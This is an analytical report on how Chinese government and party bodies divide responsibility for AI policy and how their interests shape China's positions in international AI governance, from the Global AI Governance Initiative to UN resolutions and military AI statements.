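# How Chinese Government Agencies Shape China's Positions on International AI Governance

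## How does China divide responsibility for AI among party and state bodies?

International AI governance means the rules, technical standards, organisations and talks through which governments try to manage artificial intelligence across borders. In October 2023, Chinese leader Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, a statement of principles. In July 2026, China and other states signed a treaty in Shanghai founding the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed. Chinese officials also discuss AI at the United Nations, and in 2026 they agreed with the United States to open a government dialogue on it.

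China divides responsibility for AI among several bodies. The Foreign Ministry presents China's positions abroad, an internet regulator writes most of the country's binding AI rules, and an economic planning agency runs the programme for spreading AI through the economy. Two more ministries deal with research and industry, and the city of Shanghai hosts the main annual AI conference. Officials in these bodies answer to different superiors and have different jobs, so they can want different things from the same diplomatic initiative. It is hard to establish how far these differences shape what China says abroad, because the Communist Party publishes little about how it reaches decisions.

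### Party and state

China has parallel party and government hierarchies, and the party's is superior. The party's top body is the Politburo Standing Committee, which Xi heads as general secretary, followed by the larger Politburo. *New Foreign Policy Actors in China* (Jakobson and Knox, 2010), which draws on 71 interviews, describes the Standing Committee as the ultimate decision-maker on foreign policy. The highest government body is the State Council, a cabinet under Premier Li Qiang, whose vice premiers each oversee a group of ministries. *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, a 2026 guide to the Chinese AI bureaucracy by the analyst Matt Sheehan, says that real political power lies with the party, which exercises it through direct reporting lines or through party committees within state organisations.

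Party commissions connect the party and state hierarchies. Each is a group of senior leaders that directs the ministries working in one policy field. The commissions grew out of "leading groups", which Carol Lee Hamrin examined in a chapter of Lieberthal and Lampton's *Bureaucracy, Politics, and Decision Making in Post-Mao China* (1992). A leading group put a Politburo member in charge of a cluster of related bureaucracies. It prepared material for the top leaders, started policy research and settled some issues that lower levels could not. The party did not announce the groups' members, and the groups did not appear on organisational charts. In 2018 the party turned several of them into standing commissions, including three of the four that matter most for AI: those for foreign affairs, cyberspace and the economy. It revived the fourth, for science and technology, in 2023.

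Each commission has an office that does its daily work, and sometimes that office is also a state agency. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, is also the office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission. The science ministry has housed the office of the science commission since 2023. *以网络生态治理更好服务国家造福人民* (Zhuang, 2026), an article on online governance in the party journal *Qiushi*, lists its author, Zhuang Rongwen, as director of both the CAC and the cyberspace commission's office, and as deputy head of the party's propaganda department.

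The central commissions reveal little about their meetings, but local newspapers report on the meetings of their provincial counterparts. *省委网络安全和信息化委员会会议召开* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) describes a September meeting of the cyberspace commission in Henan province. The provincial party secretary chaired it, and the governor, who heads the provincial government, attended as his deputy. Officials from the departments for industry, policing, data and telecommunications reported on their work to the party secretary, as did the party's own cyberspace office.

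According to Sheehan, almost all of China's AI regulations have come from the ministries, the CAC and the planning commission, while the bodies above them give political direction and approval. But the State Council itself issued the two big development plans, the New Generation AI Development Plan of 2017 and the AI+ plan of 2025.

### Why rank matters

Chinese organisations have formal ranks, and one cannot give binding orders to another of equal rank. The five central agencies in this account all have ministerial rank, as does Shanghai, a city with the status of a province. If Chinese diplomats wanted to promise foreign governments that Chinese companies' models would undergo a particular safety test, the CAC would probably have to write the requirement, and institutes under the industry ministry might have to run the test. The diplomats cannot give orders to either, so they would have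 to persuade both or find a leader who outranks everyone involved and is willing to decide.

Kenneth Lieberthal, in his introduction to the 1992 volume, treated it as a basic feature of Chinese government that many decisions need the agreement of several bodies, none of which has authority over the others. For AI, Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a 2026 briefing on the US-China dialogue, judges that the Foreign Ministry lacks the technical capacity, rank and budget to direct the agencies that manage the technology at home. Bodies that are formally equal also differ in influence. Sheehan places the CAC and the planning commission slightly above the other ministries in his chart because of their growing importance in AI policy.

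Officials have a personal rank too, and party rank counts for more than a government title. When Jakobson and Knox did their research, the head of the party's International Department outranked the foreign minister, Yang Jiechi, in the party. One Chinese professor told them that he felt sorry for Yang, who came fifth or sixth in protocol on state visits. The present minister, Wang Yi, joined the Politburo in 2022, which puts him above the heads of the other agencies, and soon afterwards took charge of the office of the Central Foreign Affairs Commission. His seniority may make officials in ministries of equal rank more willing to listen to the foreign ministry, but its staff still cannot give them orders.

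### The agencies and the leaders above them

The **Foreign Ministry** (MFA) represents China in international talks on AI. Its Department of Arms Control coordinates AI work within the ministry, and the department's head also holds the title of coordinator for AI affairs.

The **Cyberspace Administration** (CAC) writes and enforces most binding AI rules, including those on generative AI and on labelling AI-made content. According to Zhuang, regulation has widened from online information to data, algorithms, large models and AI agents.

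The **science ministry** (MOST) plans and funds research and, through the science commission, advises the leadership on where the technology is heading.

The **industry ministry** (MIIT) promotes AI in industry and co-signs the CAC's regulations. Its institutes do much of the technical and standards work behind those regulations.

The **planning commission** (NDRC) is the economic planning agency. It leads the AI+ programme and reportedly coordinates AI policy across the ministries.

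The **Shanghai government** hosts the World AI Conference, an annual trade fair that now includes a diplomatic meeting. The city is also the chosen headquarters of the new World AI Cooperation Organization.

The police and intelligence ministries, the armed forces, and the commerce ministry, which handles export controls, also have a stake in AI. Asia Society's analysts suspect that parts of the security apparatus have more power over AI than the Foreign Ministry but are much less visible to foreigners.

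Above the agencies stand a handful of senior leaders. The table gives their positions as of 7 December 2026.

| Body | Senior leader | Source of the leader's influence |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign Ministry | Wang Yi, under Xi Jinping | Wang is the minister; Xi chairs the Central Foreign Affairs Commission |
| Cyberspace Administration | Cai Qi | Chairs the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission |
| Science ministry | Ding Xuexiang | Chairs the Central Science and Technology Commission |
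| Planning commission | Ding Xuexiang and He Lifeng | Ding has it in his State Council portfolio; He once headed it and runs the office of the party's economic commission |
| Industry ministry | Zhang Guoqing | Has it in his State Council portfolio |
| Shanghai | Zhang Guoqing | Party secretary of the city |

Recent public reports confirm the main posts, while the commission chairs and portfolios come from Sheehan and Asia Society. Cai is Xi's chief of staff and ranks fifth in the party (Ma, *Xi Jinping’s ‘chief of staff’ Cai Qi takes Central Party School helm*, June 2026). He was still on the Standing Committee on 25 November (Xinhua, *Senior CPC official meets PCC delegation*, 2026). Ding, who ranks just below him, toured Jiangxi province as vice premier that month (Xinhua, *Chinese vice premier stresses high-quality development in east China's Jiangxi*, 2026). He Lifeng, also a vice premier,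 usually negotiates trade with Washington. He called for more financial support for AI while inspecting companies in Beijing in early November (Xinhua, *Chinese vice premier stresses integration of sci-tech and industrial innovation*, 2026). Wang Yi, as foreign minister, met Luxembourg's deputy prime minister on 3 December (CGTN, *China's top diplomat holds talks with deputy PM of Luxembourg*, 2026).

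Zhang took up his second post on 7 December, when the party made him secretary of Shanghai while he remained vice premier, according to CNA's *China's Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing will serve as Shanghai party chief* (2026). His predecessor, Chen Jining, is under investigation. If Zhang keeps his industrial portfolio, he will oversee both the industry ministry and the city that hosts China's AI diplomacy. More changes are likely soon, because the next party congress, the five-yearly meeting that renews the leadership, falls in the second half of 2027, according to Xinhua's *Senior CPC official urges full promotion of Party plenum's guiding principles* (2026).

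Formal portfolios can mislead, as the planning commission shows. Ding is formally responsible for it, but He Lifeng was its vice-chair and then its chair between 2014 and 2022, and Sheehan calls its current head, Zheng Shanjie, He Lifeng's protégé. Sheehan says he does not know how these ties matter in practice.

### Strategy or bargaining?

There are two broad ways to explain a government's position. The simpler one treats the state as a single actor whose leaders identify a problem, compare the options and choose whatever serves their goals best. On this view, China promotes a new AI organisation because its leaders expect to gain influence over global rules, and it hardly matters which ministry drafted the proposal. Much of the older scholarship on China took this approach, explaining policy almost entirely by what the top leaders believed and wanted.

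The alternative is to look inside the government. The best-known statement of this approach is *Essence of Decision* (1971), the American political scientist Graham Allison's study of the Cuban missile crisis. Allison argued that a rational-actor account leaves out organisational routine and bargaining among officials. Part of what a government does results from large organisations following standard procedures. Officials with different responsibilities also see different stakes in the same question and bargain over the answer, which may be a compromise that none of them would have chosen alone. Political scientists call this the bureaucratic politics model.

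Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg developed a Chinese counterpart in a 1988 study, to which Kjeld Erik Brødsgaard traces the term "fragmented authoritarianism". The theory holds that authority below the very top of the Chinese system is fragmented and disjointed. Agencies bargain, which Lieberthal defines as negotiating over resources while each can in effect veto the outcome. Lieberthal found that nobody seriously questioned the leaders' right to take any decision they saw fit. However, bureaucrats influenced what information reached the leaders beforehand and how subordinates carried out the decision afterwards. Susan Shirk, in the same volume, added that agencies bargain within a framework set by the leaders' political line.

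Jakobson and Knox applied this kind of analysis to foreign policy. They called the Foreign Ministry "merely one actor" in the field, and most of the people they interviewed thought its power had declined. Global issues had grown more technical, so diplomats had to rely on other agencies' expertise while competing with them for influence. Foreign ministers had also lost standing in the party.

In Jakobson and Knox's account of the 2009 climate summit in Copenhagen, Chinese officials disagreed within their delegation in ways an outside observer could miss. Foreign governments saw China reject fixed emissions targets, which is easy to explain as the strategy of a fast-growing economy. The planning commission, which was responsible for climate policy at home, led the delegation at first and would not move from China's opening position. The diplomats leaned towards compromise because they did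 not want China to be blamed for wrecking an agreement. Premier Wen Jiabao arrived for the last days and sided with the diplomats in a crucial meeting. The planning commission's senior representative opposed him, and no compromise followed. Jakobson and Knox cite an interview with a Chinese official who attended the summit, so the story may be one participant's version. The strategic explanation may also still hold, since the planners may have had a better idea of what the leadership as a whole would accept.

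There are also reasons to be cautious about applying fragmented authoritarianism to AI diplomacy. Lieberthal divided the core of the Chinese state into six clusters of bureaucracies, none of which covered foreign affairs, and acknowledged that the evidence for the theory came overwhelmingly from the economic cluster. Contributors who studied education, personnel and the military found much less bargaining there than in the economic cluster. Lieberthal concluded that bargaining requires, at least, that tangible resources are at stake and that officials have some leeway in how they implement the policy.

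AI diplomacy meets these conditions only in part. Agencies have something to bargain over when a new international organisation brings a headquarters, jobs and a budget, or when a national network of AI safety institutes may bring funds and access to foreigners. A sentence in a UN statement about keeping AI under human control brings no agency any money. If the theory is right, agencies should argue more often over who owns an institution or programme than over the wording of principles.

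### What Xi's centralisation changed

Both bodies of research describe China before Xi took over in 2012. Lieberthal wrote about the 1980s. Jakobson and Knox wrote when Hu Jintao led a Standing Committee that worked by consensus, so an interest group could affect policy by winning over a single member. Xi has since taken much more authority for himself, largely through the party commissions. An article in War on the Rocks, an online journal on security policy, concludes that his leadership of several commissions has reduced bureaucratic fragmentation.

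Lieberthal attributed the growing fragmentation of the 1980s partly to leaders who had stopped punishing officials for backing losing proposals and who relied less on ideology for control. Xi has tightened discipline again. In October 2026 the party's Central Committee passed a resolution on "full and rigorous" self-governance, and the investigation of Chen Jining, a sitting Politburo member, became public within a month. Officials therefore have good reason to be careful about how hard they push for their agency's interests.

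Asia Society's analysts reach nearly the opposite conclusion about AI, calling the system "fragmented by design." They think it has become more fragmented since the 2022 party congress because Xi has divided AI among several leaders' portfolios without giving any one of them responsibility for all of it.

The two judgements differ less than they seem to, because they concern different levels of decision-making. Xi can end any dispute that reaches him, but most questions about AI standards or conference agendas presumably never do. For those questions, the agencies still lack a common superior who has time for the subject. Zhuang's *Qiushi* article supports this reading. Zhuang heads one of the best-connected agencies in the system, and fourteen years into Xi's rule he writes that difficult problems of online governance often involve several departments and asks for closer coordination and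 joint enforcement. He is writing about online content in general, so the passage is only indirect evidence about AI.

Centralisation may also have changed how agencies compete. In the 1992 volume, Nina Halpern studied the research institutes that advised Premier Zhao Ziyang in the 1980s and found that bargaining did not describe their dealings with the top leaders well. The institutes were less interested in trading resources than in influencing how the leaders thought about policy, and they competed with the ministries and one another to convince Zhao. Halpern called this "competitive persuasion". Asia Society's analysts see something similar today when they ask which officials can explain advanced AI to Xi and influence his view of its risks. If decisions are now made this way, access to Xi and the few people around him is more useful to an agency than a veto.

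### What outsiders can and cannot see

Four kinds of public evidence help show which agencies are responsible for AI. Chinese regulations list the agencies that issued them, and the order of the names usually indicates which one led. The planning commission's move to second place on key AI regulations from mid-2023 is one of the few public signs of its coordinating role, which the leadership never announced. Another kind of evidence is who publishes a document. Two technical bodies under the CAC, and no diplomats, published the AI Safety Governance Framework, China's most detailed official list of AI risks. The other two kinds are who leads a delegation and who hosts an event. The CAC hosts the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, and Shanghai hosts the World AI Conference.

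It is easy to read too much into the order in which agencies are listed or the signatures on a document. When Chinese and American officials held their first AI dialogue in Geneva in May 2024, the Chinese summary named the Foreign Ministry first, followed by the science ministry, the planning commission, the CAC and the industry ministry. The Central Foreign Affairs Commission came last, though Xi chairs it and it stands above the Foreign Ministry. An agency's place on a list may reflect protocol or the subject of the meeting, so it is a poor measure of power. A signature shows that an agency agreed to a text, but not how much its officials contributed to it or whether they had opposed it.

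Drafts, objections and advice to the leaders are not public, and the Standing Committee does not publish its agenda or discussions. Even after 71 interviews, Jakobson and Knox thought it impossible to assess credibly how much influence any one person or agency had on a given committee decision. They identified only who was trying to influence policy and what those people wanted.

Sheehan gives a similar warning about his map of the AI bureaucracy. He writes that turf wars between agencies and individuals are "really hard to understand from the outside" and asks readers to treat parts of his analysis as informed speculation. Some lines in his charts represent control that exists only on paper, while others represent informal control. Several of his most interesting claims come from conversations with unnamed people.

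Strategy and bargaining can also be hard to tell apart because both can produce the same visible results. Five ministries might sign a regulation because the leadership assigned each of them a part, or because they negotiated for months. Inferring an agency's interests from its mandate and then using those interests to explain its behaviour also proves little. Better evidence of bargaining, which is scarce for AI, would be two agencies taking incompatible positions at the same time, a decision that stalls until a senior leader intervenes, or a participant's account of a dispute, corroborated by other sources.

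## What does the Foreign Ministry want from AI diplomacy?

The Foreign Ministry's AI work is easier to follow than that of most Chinese agencies because much of its job is stating positions in public. Its documents and speeches show fairly clearly what China asks of other governments. But they rarely show whether a request came from the ministry, another agency or the leadership, so any account of what the ministry itself wants is partly inference.

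### AI in the Department of Arms Control

The Foreign Ministry's Department of Arms Control lists AI among its subjects, alongside nuclear issues, chemical and biological weapons, missiles and information security. Its web page *Artificial Intelligence Issues* lists seven documents dated between November 2022 and September 2025. Although most of the department's other subjects are weapons, only one of the seven, a document China submitted to the United Nations in April 2025, is specifically about military AI. The other six deal with ethics, general principles of governance, help for developing countries and economic cooperation.

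Sun Xiaobo, who heads the department, is also the ministry's Coordinator for AI Affairs. The ministry does not seem to have announced when it created this post, but Sun held it by 20 October 2025, when he opened a course for foreign officials at East China Normal University, according to the ministry's notice *The 3rd Workshop on AI Capacity Building Held in Shanghai* (2025). *Coordinator for AI Affairs of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs Attends Press* (2026) reports that he answered journalists' questions in July 2026, ahead of the World AI Conference. A month later he spoke for the ministry at a conference in Xi'an, where the UN's deputy secretary-general, Amina Mohammed, was a guest. On these occasions he explained China's policy, welcomed foreign officials and promoted the ministry's programmes. His title refers to the Foreign Ministry's own AI work, and nothing public suggests that he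 can instruct the CAC or the industry ministry.

Placing AI in this department has affected where China promotes its proposals. Less than a week after Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, China's ambassador to the UN, Zhang Jun, asked the secretary-general to circulate it to all member states. His *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023) made the request under five General Assembly agenda items. Two concerned technology for sustainable development, and the others concerned information security, cybercrime and the treaty banning biological weapons.

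China has also taken its AI diplomacy to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). A 2025 statement by its delegation there, *中国代表团在禁化武组织第110届执理会议题9“新兴技术”下所作发言*, described China's general AI initiatives and warned against letting AI become a rich countries' club. It also reported on a workshop that China and the OPCW held in Shanghai that June, which trained 39 people from 28 countries in uses of AI in chemistry. An agency without arms control contacts would have been less likely to think of this forum.

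The same diplomats handle both civilian and military AI. Fu Cong, for example, ran the ministry's Department of Arms Control from 2018 to 2022 and later, as ambassador to the UN, presented China's resolution on AI for developing countries.

The department's background may also have influenced China's arguments. Arms control diplomats are used to the complaint that restrictions on dangerous technology deprive poorer countries of its peaceful uses. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, combines a ban on spreading weapons with a right to civilian nuclear energy. China objects in much the same way to American restrictions on AI chips. But trade or industry officials would have had their own reasons to make that objection, so it is weak evidence of the department's influence.

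### The Global AI Governance Initiative

Xi announced the Initiative at the Belt and Road Forum in Beijing in October 2023, two weeks before Britain's AI Safety Summit. The CAC seems to have published it first. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, links to a CAC page dated 18 October, two days before the date on the Foreign Ministry's English version. IAPP's *China launches Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), a news item from a privacy professionals' association, attributed the release to the CAC, citing the South China Morning Post. This suggests the CAC helped prepare the document, though it does not establish who wrote which part.

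The English text of the ministry's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) makes eleven recommendations. In the most technical passage, on risk, China calls for a system of testing and assessment based on risk levels, with different rules for different categories of AI. It says developers should make their systems more explainable and predictable and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", and that it should be possible to review, monitor and trace what the systems do. China also asks governments to work together to stop terrorists and organised criminals from misusing AI. The text has no thresholds, deadlines or means of enforcement.

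On sovereignty, the Initiative requires anyone who supplies AI to another country to obey that country's laws. China opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation or interfere in other countries' "social systems and social order". The last phrase is broad enough to cover political content that a government considers destabilising. The wording offers reassurance to countries that buy Chinese AI and supports China's claim that foreign AI services must follow Chinese content rules.

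The passage on supply chains is aimed at the United States, although it does not name the country. A year earlier, the American government had begun restricting China's access to advanced chips, and Japan and the Netherlands later joined. The Initiative opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to hold back other countries' AI. It also opposes disrupting the supply chain through technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures", China's usual term for sanctions and export controls. The Initiative calls for all countries to have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system, and to share AI technology on open-source terms.

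The Chinese text is sharper in places. It describes obstructing other countries' AI and blocking the supply chain as malicious, a word that the English version leaves out of this passage. It also says that suppliers should accept the jurisdiction of the other country's law, while the English version says only that they should abide by it. The translators may have softened the document for foreign readers, but the changes could also be stylistic.

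In the last recommendation, China supports "discussions within the United Nations framework" on setting up an international institution to govern AI. China does not describe the institution's powers or commit to joining it.

The agencies that then explained the Initiative to journalists were mainly domestic. On 24 November 2023 the China Public Diplomacy Association, which works under the Foreign Ministry's direction, invited Chinese and foreign media to a briefing in Beijing. The speakers were Gao Lin, head of the CAC's cybersecurity coordination bureau, and Liu Bochao, a deputy director of the industry ministry's science and technology department. *The Chinese government briefed foreign media on its "Global AI Governance Initiative"*, in the newsletter Geopolitechs, reproduces their remarks from state television. Gao, whose agency regulates AI, spent much of his time on industrial grievances.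 He criticised the "malicious blockade" of the supply chain and asked how countries could govern AI together if they could not develop it together. Liu talked about China's large market and said his ministry would explore cooperation with the United States.

The newsletter speculated that promoting China's position abroad had become a performance target for all three agencies. The diplomats may instead have supplied the venue and left the content to officials who knew more about AI. Either way, the two domestic agencies had no apparent difficulty supporting a text that served them both. According to SESEC, Gao had suggested at a standards conference earlier that month that China use the Initiative as a guide for technical standards.

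### From principles to a programme

On 1 July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build the infrastructure, skills and institutions they need to use and govern AI. It had more than 140 sponsors, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*, and the United States supported it. In March the assembly had adopted, also by consensus, an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, with 123 co-sponsors including China.

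China's 2024 resolution in the UN General Assembly, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence*, encourages member states to offer training, joint research, technical assistance and financing. It also encourages them to transfer technology "on mutually agreed terms", so no state is obliged to transfer any. *China's Strategy for Global AI Governance* (2025), by Guangyu Qiao-Franco and Annelotte van Beek, says that the American resolution emphasised human rights, while China's stressed development and an open business environment. This is right about the emphasis, but the Chinese resolution also repeatedly calls for respect for human rights.

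The resolution is considerably milder than the 2023 Initiative. It calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI and does not mention coercive measures, exclusive groups or the supply chain. The United States could accept this language, but Fu Cong used it to criticize US policy when he spoke to journalists on the day of the vote. He condemned a rule that the US Treasury had proposed ten days earlier to restrict American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum computing, and said that such actions did not foster an inclusive business environment.

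China followed the resolution with its own programme. In September 2024, Foreign Minister Wang Yi announced the AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All at a UN meeting hosted by China and Zambia. According to Geopolitechs, the plan has five "visions" and ten actions, and covers infrastructure, the use of AI in industry, training, data and safety. NetEase reported that a ministry spokesperson promised ten seminars, mainly for developing countries, by the end of 2025. According to the ministry's text of his speech, Wang said that the government and the UN secretariat had already held a first workshop in Shanghai, with participants from nearly 40 countries.

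That December, China and Zambia launched the Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building. Groups of friends are informal groups of UN members that support a cause. Representatives of more than 80 other countries, including the United States, France and Britain, attended the first meeting, according to China Daily's *China-proposed group to boost AI cooperation*, though their countries did not necessarily join. The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), a national body for scientists, co-sponsored a follow-up event in May 2025 with the Chinese and Zambian missions to the UN. The event drew over 100 people from more than 70 countries and international organisations (CAST's *UN Hosts Meeting on AI Capacity-Building Cooperation, Co-sponsored by China and Zambia* (2025)).

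The workshops have continued. Officials from over 20 countries attended the one in Shanghai in October 2025, which the ministry called the third in its series. Whether China delivered ten seminars by the end of 2025 depends on what else it counts. The OPCW course, for example, might qualify. Global Times' *China to work with all parties to ensure AI delivers sustainable value* (2026) describes a course at Peking University in September 2026 attended by representatives of 37 countries. When China released a progress report on the plan in October 2026, the ministry's spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, invited more countries to join the new World AI Cooperation Organization. Participant numbers are the easiest results to report, but they are weak evidence of whether officials could do more with AI once they got home.

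China released the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, two months before it announced the AI+ International Cooperation Initiative. Most of the plan's thirteen points are about development: spreading AI through industry, building data centres and clean power, sharing data, supporting open-source software and using AI in public services. In the tenth point, which is about safety, China proposes risk assessments, a system for testing models, research on making AI more interpretable, and arrangements for sharing information about threats and responding to emergencies. In another point, it proposes that countries recognise one another's safety assessments.

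In the eleventh point, China calls the UN the "main channel" and supports two new UN bodies, a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which are more specific than the unnamed institution of 2023. The plan drops the earlier passage on military AI and the demand that AI remain under human control, though it does call for AI to be "controllable". It also replaces the earlier attack on coercive measures with a call to remove technology barriers. Much of the rest of the plan falls within other agencies' responsibilities. The phrase "AI Plus" comes from the domestic programme that the planning commission leads, and common standards for computing power are closer to the industry ministry's work. Other agencies probably contributed, but the published text does not name them.

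### What the ministry stands to gain

The ministry most clearly wants support from developing countries. All of these documents promise them something, and the ministry has backed these promises by running workshops and maintaining a coalition at the UN. Diplomats benefit directly when many governments sponsor their resolutions or attend their meetings. Qiao-Franco and van Beek trace the emphasis on equal benefits and participation to around 2019 and attribute it to fear of isolation, as American controls tightened and Western governments cooperated more closely on technology. Chinese scholars had been recommending closer ties with developing countries because the West seemed an unwilling partner.

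But other parts of the government also gain from this policy. The two researchers also think that partnerships in Asia, Africa and the Middle East help Chinese companies find customers and gain acceptance for Chinese technical standards. A workshop for foreign officials could serve these goals as well as diplomatic ones. The texts therefore support the claim that the ministry wants these countries' backing, but they don't show that the policy began with the ministry.

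A central role for the UN would also suit the ministry, whose diplomats run China's UN missions in New York and Geneva. Moving AI questions to the UN makes other agencies more dependent on those diplomats. Ministry officials defend the UN's role even when asked about other subjects. In September 2026 a journalist asked Guo whether the new AI dialogue with the United States meant that China had changed its approach to global governance. He repeated that the UN should be the main channel and described the dialogue as a separate path that was also important, according to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026).

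But the ministry has asked for much less than a powerful UN regulator. The 2024 resolution supports a "central and coordinating role" for the UN only in development cooperation. That September, Wang Yi called for an AI governance mechanism within the UN, open to all countries, according to the ministry's summary. Qiao-Franco and van Beek note that China has not specified the powers of such a body. They conclude from this and from remarks by Zhang Jun and Fu Cong that China wanted an inclusive forum that left governments free to write their own rules. Such a forum fits the ministry's interest quite well, because diplomats can lead a discussion without needing the CAC to change any regulations.

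The ministry evidently wants the UN to have a central place in AI governance, but it will also use other forums when they offer China more influence. China set up the World AI Cooperation Organization under a separate treaty, although Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu said he hoped that it and the UN dialogue would reinforce each other (*Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the United Nations High-level Meeting*, 2025). In October 2026, Wang Yi told two American visitors that China and the United States should "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards" (*China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance*, Xinhua, 2026).

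The third likely interest is China's standing abroad and the ministry's own standing at home. Its officials list their achievements in nearly the same order wherever they speak, starting with Xi's Initiative and going on to the resolution and the Action Plan. Fu Cong did so in May 2025, the delegation to the OPCW later that year, and Sun in Xi'an in August 2026. In *Remarks at the Convening on AI and Human Development*, Sun (2026) called these achievements a steady supply of "international public goods". Officials use the list to present China to foreign governments as a responsible power and to show superiors in Beijing that the ministry has carried out the leader's initiative.

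This explanation is hard to test because almost any successful document improves a country's standing. A better test is a case in which standing conflicts with another goal, and the 2024 resolution comes close. A text that condemned export controls would have suited Chinese industry but would probably have lost China American support, and with it the consensus. The diplomats accepted vaguer wording and left the criticism for a press conference. They seem to have valued broad agreement more than an explicit condemnation. The drafts are not public, though, so China may never have proposed stronger language.

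### Military AI

The Foreign Ministry also presents China's position on military uses of AI. According to Qiao-Franco and van Beek, China was among the first countries to call for responsible use of AI weapons in the General Assembly's disarmament committee. It has regularly joined expert talks on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention, and submitted a position paper to a review conference on conventional weapons in December 2021. Its diplomats have used these meetings to accuse the United States, usually without naming it, of seeking "absolute military superiority".

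The 2023 Initiative calls on all countries, especially major ones, to develop and use military AI prudently and responsibly, but gives the subject only one sentence. The 2024 resolution excludes it. When the resolution passed, Fu told journalists that the military side was still very important and that China broadly supported other countries' plans for a separate resolution. The General Assembly adopted one later that year, and China responded to it with the April 2025 submission. In September 2025, Ma Zhaoxu told the Security Council that countries must keep to peaceful use and ensure that AI is safe and controllable (*Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting* (2025)).

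Shen Jian, the ambassador for disarmament, gave a fuller statement at a UN meeting on 15 June 2026. He described the military use of AI as an irreversible trend, so China was not proposing to stop it. He asked countries to be prudent, respect humanitarian principles and settle the rules through consultation. He also said that all "relevant weapon systems" should stay under human control at all times, according to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026).

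The university's summary does not define "relevant", so a government could accept the principle and still decide that a particular drone or missile defence system falls outside it. Shen also wanted rules that rest on consensus and include every country, which in practice would let any major military power block them. Ministry officials usually call the UN the main channel for governing AI, but Shen asked for it to play an "appropriate role" in the military field. This may be a sign of greater caution where weapons are involved, although one phrase in a summary is weak evidence.

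Diplomats deliver these statements, and the published accounts of Ma's and Shen's speeches do not mention the People's Liberation Army, its weapons or its procedures for keeping humans in control. The armed forces answer to the Central Military Commission, a party body that Xi chairs and that the Foreign Ministry cannot direct. Military officials probably have some say over what the ambassadors promise. The general wording may reflect their objections, but diplomats from many countries speak in similar terms at such meetings. Without drafts or accounts from participants, outsiders cannot tell how closely the ministry consults the armed forces, or whether Shen's principle has affected any Chinese weapon.

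### Borrowed expertise

Asia Society's analysts describe the ministry as weak in rank, budget and technical capacity, and this weakness is also visible in its work. Qiao-Franco and van Beek's account of who makes AI policy gives the CAC, the science ministry and the industry ministry a paragraph each. It lists the Foreign Ministry further down, with the ministries of education and transport, among agencies that contribute within their own fields. The Foreign Ministry does not even control all of China's AI work at the UN. In 2020, for instance, the education ministry organised a forum on AI in education with UNESCO, the UN's cultural and educational agency.

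When ministry officials talk about AI safety, they have to rely on rules that other agencies wrote. In Xi'an, Sun warned that some models could reportedly attack critical infrastructure. He cited China's regulation on generative AI and the AI Safety Governance Framework, both of which came from the CAC or bodies associated with it, to show that China was acting on such risks. Guo did the same on 15 September 2026, after a journalist asked about American technology executives who wanted to slow AI down. He said that countries should promptly strengthen safeguards to stop AI from getting out of control, and pointed to version 3.0 of the framework, which "relevant authorities" had released the day before (Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026)).

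The ministry also depends on others to hold its events. Universities hosted the workshops in Shanghai and Beijing, and Sun thanked the Shaanxi provincial government for its support in Xi'an. Governments often share such work, so this is only weak evidence that the ministry's budget is small, but its plans for training foreign officials do need willing partners.

Outside experts provide some of the technical knowledge and foreign contacts that the ministry lacks. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, spoke at an event alongside the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025. She argued that AI safety cooperation should rise above geopolitics and complained that some countries were trying to shut down the platforms researchers use to work together. She also said that China remained calm about the pessimism over cooperation with the United States. A retired diplomat can explore such ideas with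 foreign scientists and officials without committing her government to them, and her former colleagues can then adopt the ones that prove useful.

Xue Lan, of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, has a more academic role. In a 2024 article that Qiao-Franco and van Beek summarise, he and two co-authors recommended that China combine competition with cooperation, work through groups such as BRICS to give developing countries a greater voice, and use its experience of domestic regulation to build trust abroad. The second recommendation is very close to the ministry's policy. The Initiative came out before their article, so it is unclear whether the scholars influenced the diplomats or were developing a line that the government had already chosen.

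Other Chinese academics sit on international bodies. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences was one of the 24 experts who drafted UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics. He and Zhang Linghan, a law professor, later joined the UN's advisory body on AI. These academics give China a voice in technical discussions that few career diplomats could follow in detail.

The Foreign Ministry gets much of its advice from these experts, who also advise the agencies it depends on. Scholars from Xue's institute sit on the science ministry's expert committee on AI governance, and Xue joined industry ministry officials at the first expert meeting of a BRICS centre for AI cooperation in September 2024.

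## What does the internet regulator want from AI diplomacy?

The CAC probably wants to be free to control what AI systems tell Chinese users. The Global AI Governance Initiative supports this aim by calling for foreign suppliers to obey local law. The CAC also seems to want foreign experts to take its approach to AI risk seriously, since it publishes its main document on the subject in English. Outsiders have to infer these aims from its rules, technical documents and conferences, because it does not seem to have published any aims for AI diplomacy. The CAC needs less from other governments than the Foreign Ministry does, because its power comes from the rules it enforces on companies in China. The Foreign Ministry needs other governments to vote for its resolutions and join its coalitions.

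### Regulator and party office

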